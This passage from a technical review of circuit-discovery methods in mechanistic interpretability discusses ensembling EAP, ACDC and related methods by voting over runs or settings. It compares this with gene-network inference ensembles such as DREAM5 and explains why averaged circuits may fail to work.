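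Mondorf and colleagues suggest using more diverse methods. They tried information flow routes, a method that doesn't use interventions, but left it out because it performed clearly worse than EAP-IG. Other candidates differ more from EAP without being as weak. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, ACDC's circuits overlapped only 28–60% with those from EAP or EAP-IG.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to try combining a wider range of methods. It includes gradient methods, search methods like ACDC and two other families, partly so that researchers can check one method's circuit against another's. A study like DREAM5's could use it to compare combinations within and across these families.

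### Voting over repeated runs and settings

Most other circuit ensembles combine several runs of one method. Anani and colleagues, for example, built their certified circuits by taking a vote over random subsets of the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated ACDC runs, which improved accuracy by about five percentage points.

They also found that requiring an edge to appear in every condition can be too strict. In their larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five word-frequency conditions were enough. Those found in all five achieved only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, and the share fell as the models got larger. An edge can matter without appearing every time, because ACDC may keep a different but equally useful edge in some runs.

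Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, votes over settings instead. The method starts with one graph of learned features for a single prompt and prunes it in several ways, using different cut-offs for nodes and edges. Each edge then gets a stability score, which is the share of the pruned graphs that contain it:

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain *e*) / (total number of pruned graphs)

The consensus circuit contains only the edges with a score of 1. It is useful only if the settings differ in more than strictness. If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the circuit from the strictest setting. With three settings of this kind, the consensus matched the circuit from a single setting on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B. Parekh then used nine settings that combined strict cut-offs for nodes with loose ones for edges, or the reverse, and the consensus matched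 the circuit from a single setting on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all the settings. To test them, Parekh replaced the activations of a circuit's nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as replacing every node in the union did. Replacing the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

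However, the best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. Nobody would know the best setting in advance, so the consensus may still be a sensible default, as the community average was in DREAM. But every setting prunes the same graph, so a false edge with a large weight may survive under all of them and get a perfect stability score.

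### Combining methods and listing solutions

An ensemble of methods combines several attempts to find one answer, while an ensemble of solutions lists all the answers that fit the data equally well. TRaCE does the latter by setting upper and lower limits on the possible gene networks. Marbach and colleagues draw a similar distinction in DREAM5, between combining different methods and the older practice of using one approach to generate many models that fit the data.

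If an edge appears in every network that fits the data, the edge must exist, provided the assumptions are correct. If it appears in only some of those networks, the data can't determine whether it exists, and a vote among the networks would hide this. When inference methods disagree about an edge, at least one of them is wrong, and a vote may help. But the methods may all make the same mistake, so an edge that they all predict may still be false.

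Single knockouts couldn't determine whether the loop of A, B and C runs A→B→C→A or A→C→B→A. Averaging the two solutions gives all six edges a score of 0.5. Keeping every edge gives a network with both loops, and dropping them all gives an empty one. Neither is a possible answer, so the researcher should report the two loops as alternatives and look for an experiment that can distinguish them.

### When the average is not a valid circuit

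Circuits have the same problem, except that more than one answer can be correct. In the earlier example with four edges, the model needed a score above 6, so either the edges that add 5 and 2 or the edges that add 4 and 3 were enough. If two methods each return a different pair, both circuits work, but each edge gets only one vote. The intersection is empty, and the union is the whole network. A researcher who breaks the tie at random could choose the edges that add 3 and 2, which give a score of only 5, so the combined circuit would fail.

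Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that have few edges in common. Averaging them would not necessarily produce a third working circuit, so a researcher would need to test the combined circuit separately.

A vote over many reasonable settings would have to combine very different circuits, as Mahale (2026) shows in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale ran EAP and related methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including the replacement values, the score and the prompts, which gave 7,561 usable combinations of settings. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less, and the circuits' behaviour was almost unrelated. The circuits mainly used the early layers for 47.9% of the settings, the late layers for 43.6% and the middle layers for 8.5%. A simple vote would therefore choose the early layers, although most settings produced circuits that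 mainly used other layers.

Differences in size explain some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a third had 5,000 or more. A 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 5,000-edge circuit by more than 0.2%, even if the larger one contains all of it. Size also affected which layers ranked highest. Mahale sorted the circuits into three size classes, and 86% of those that pointed to the early layers were in the largest class, while 65% of those that pointed to the late layers were in the smallest.

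When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The settings therefore share some information that a vote could use. But when a vote combines circuits of all sizes, the result depends on how many large and small ones the researcher includes.
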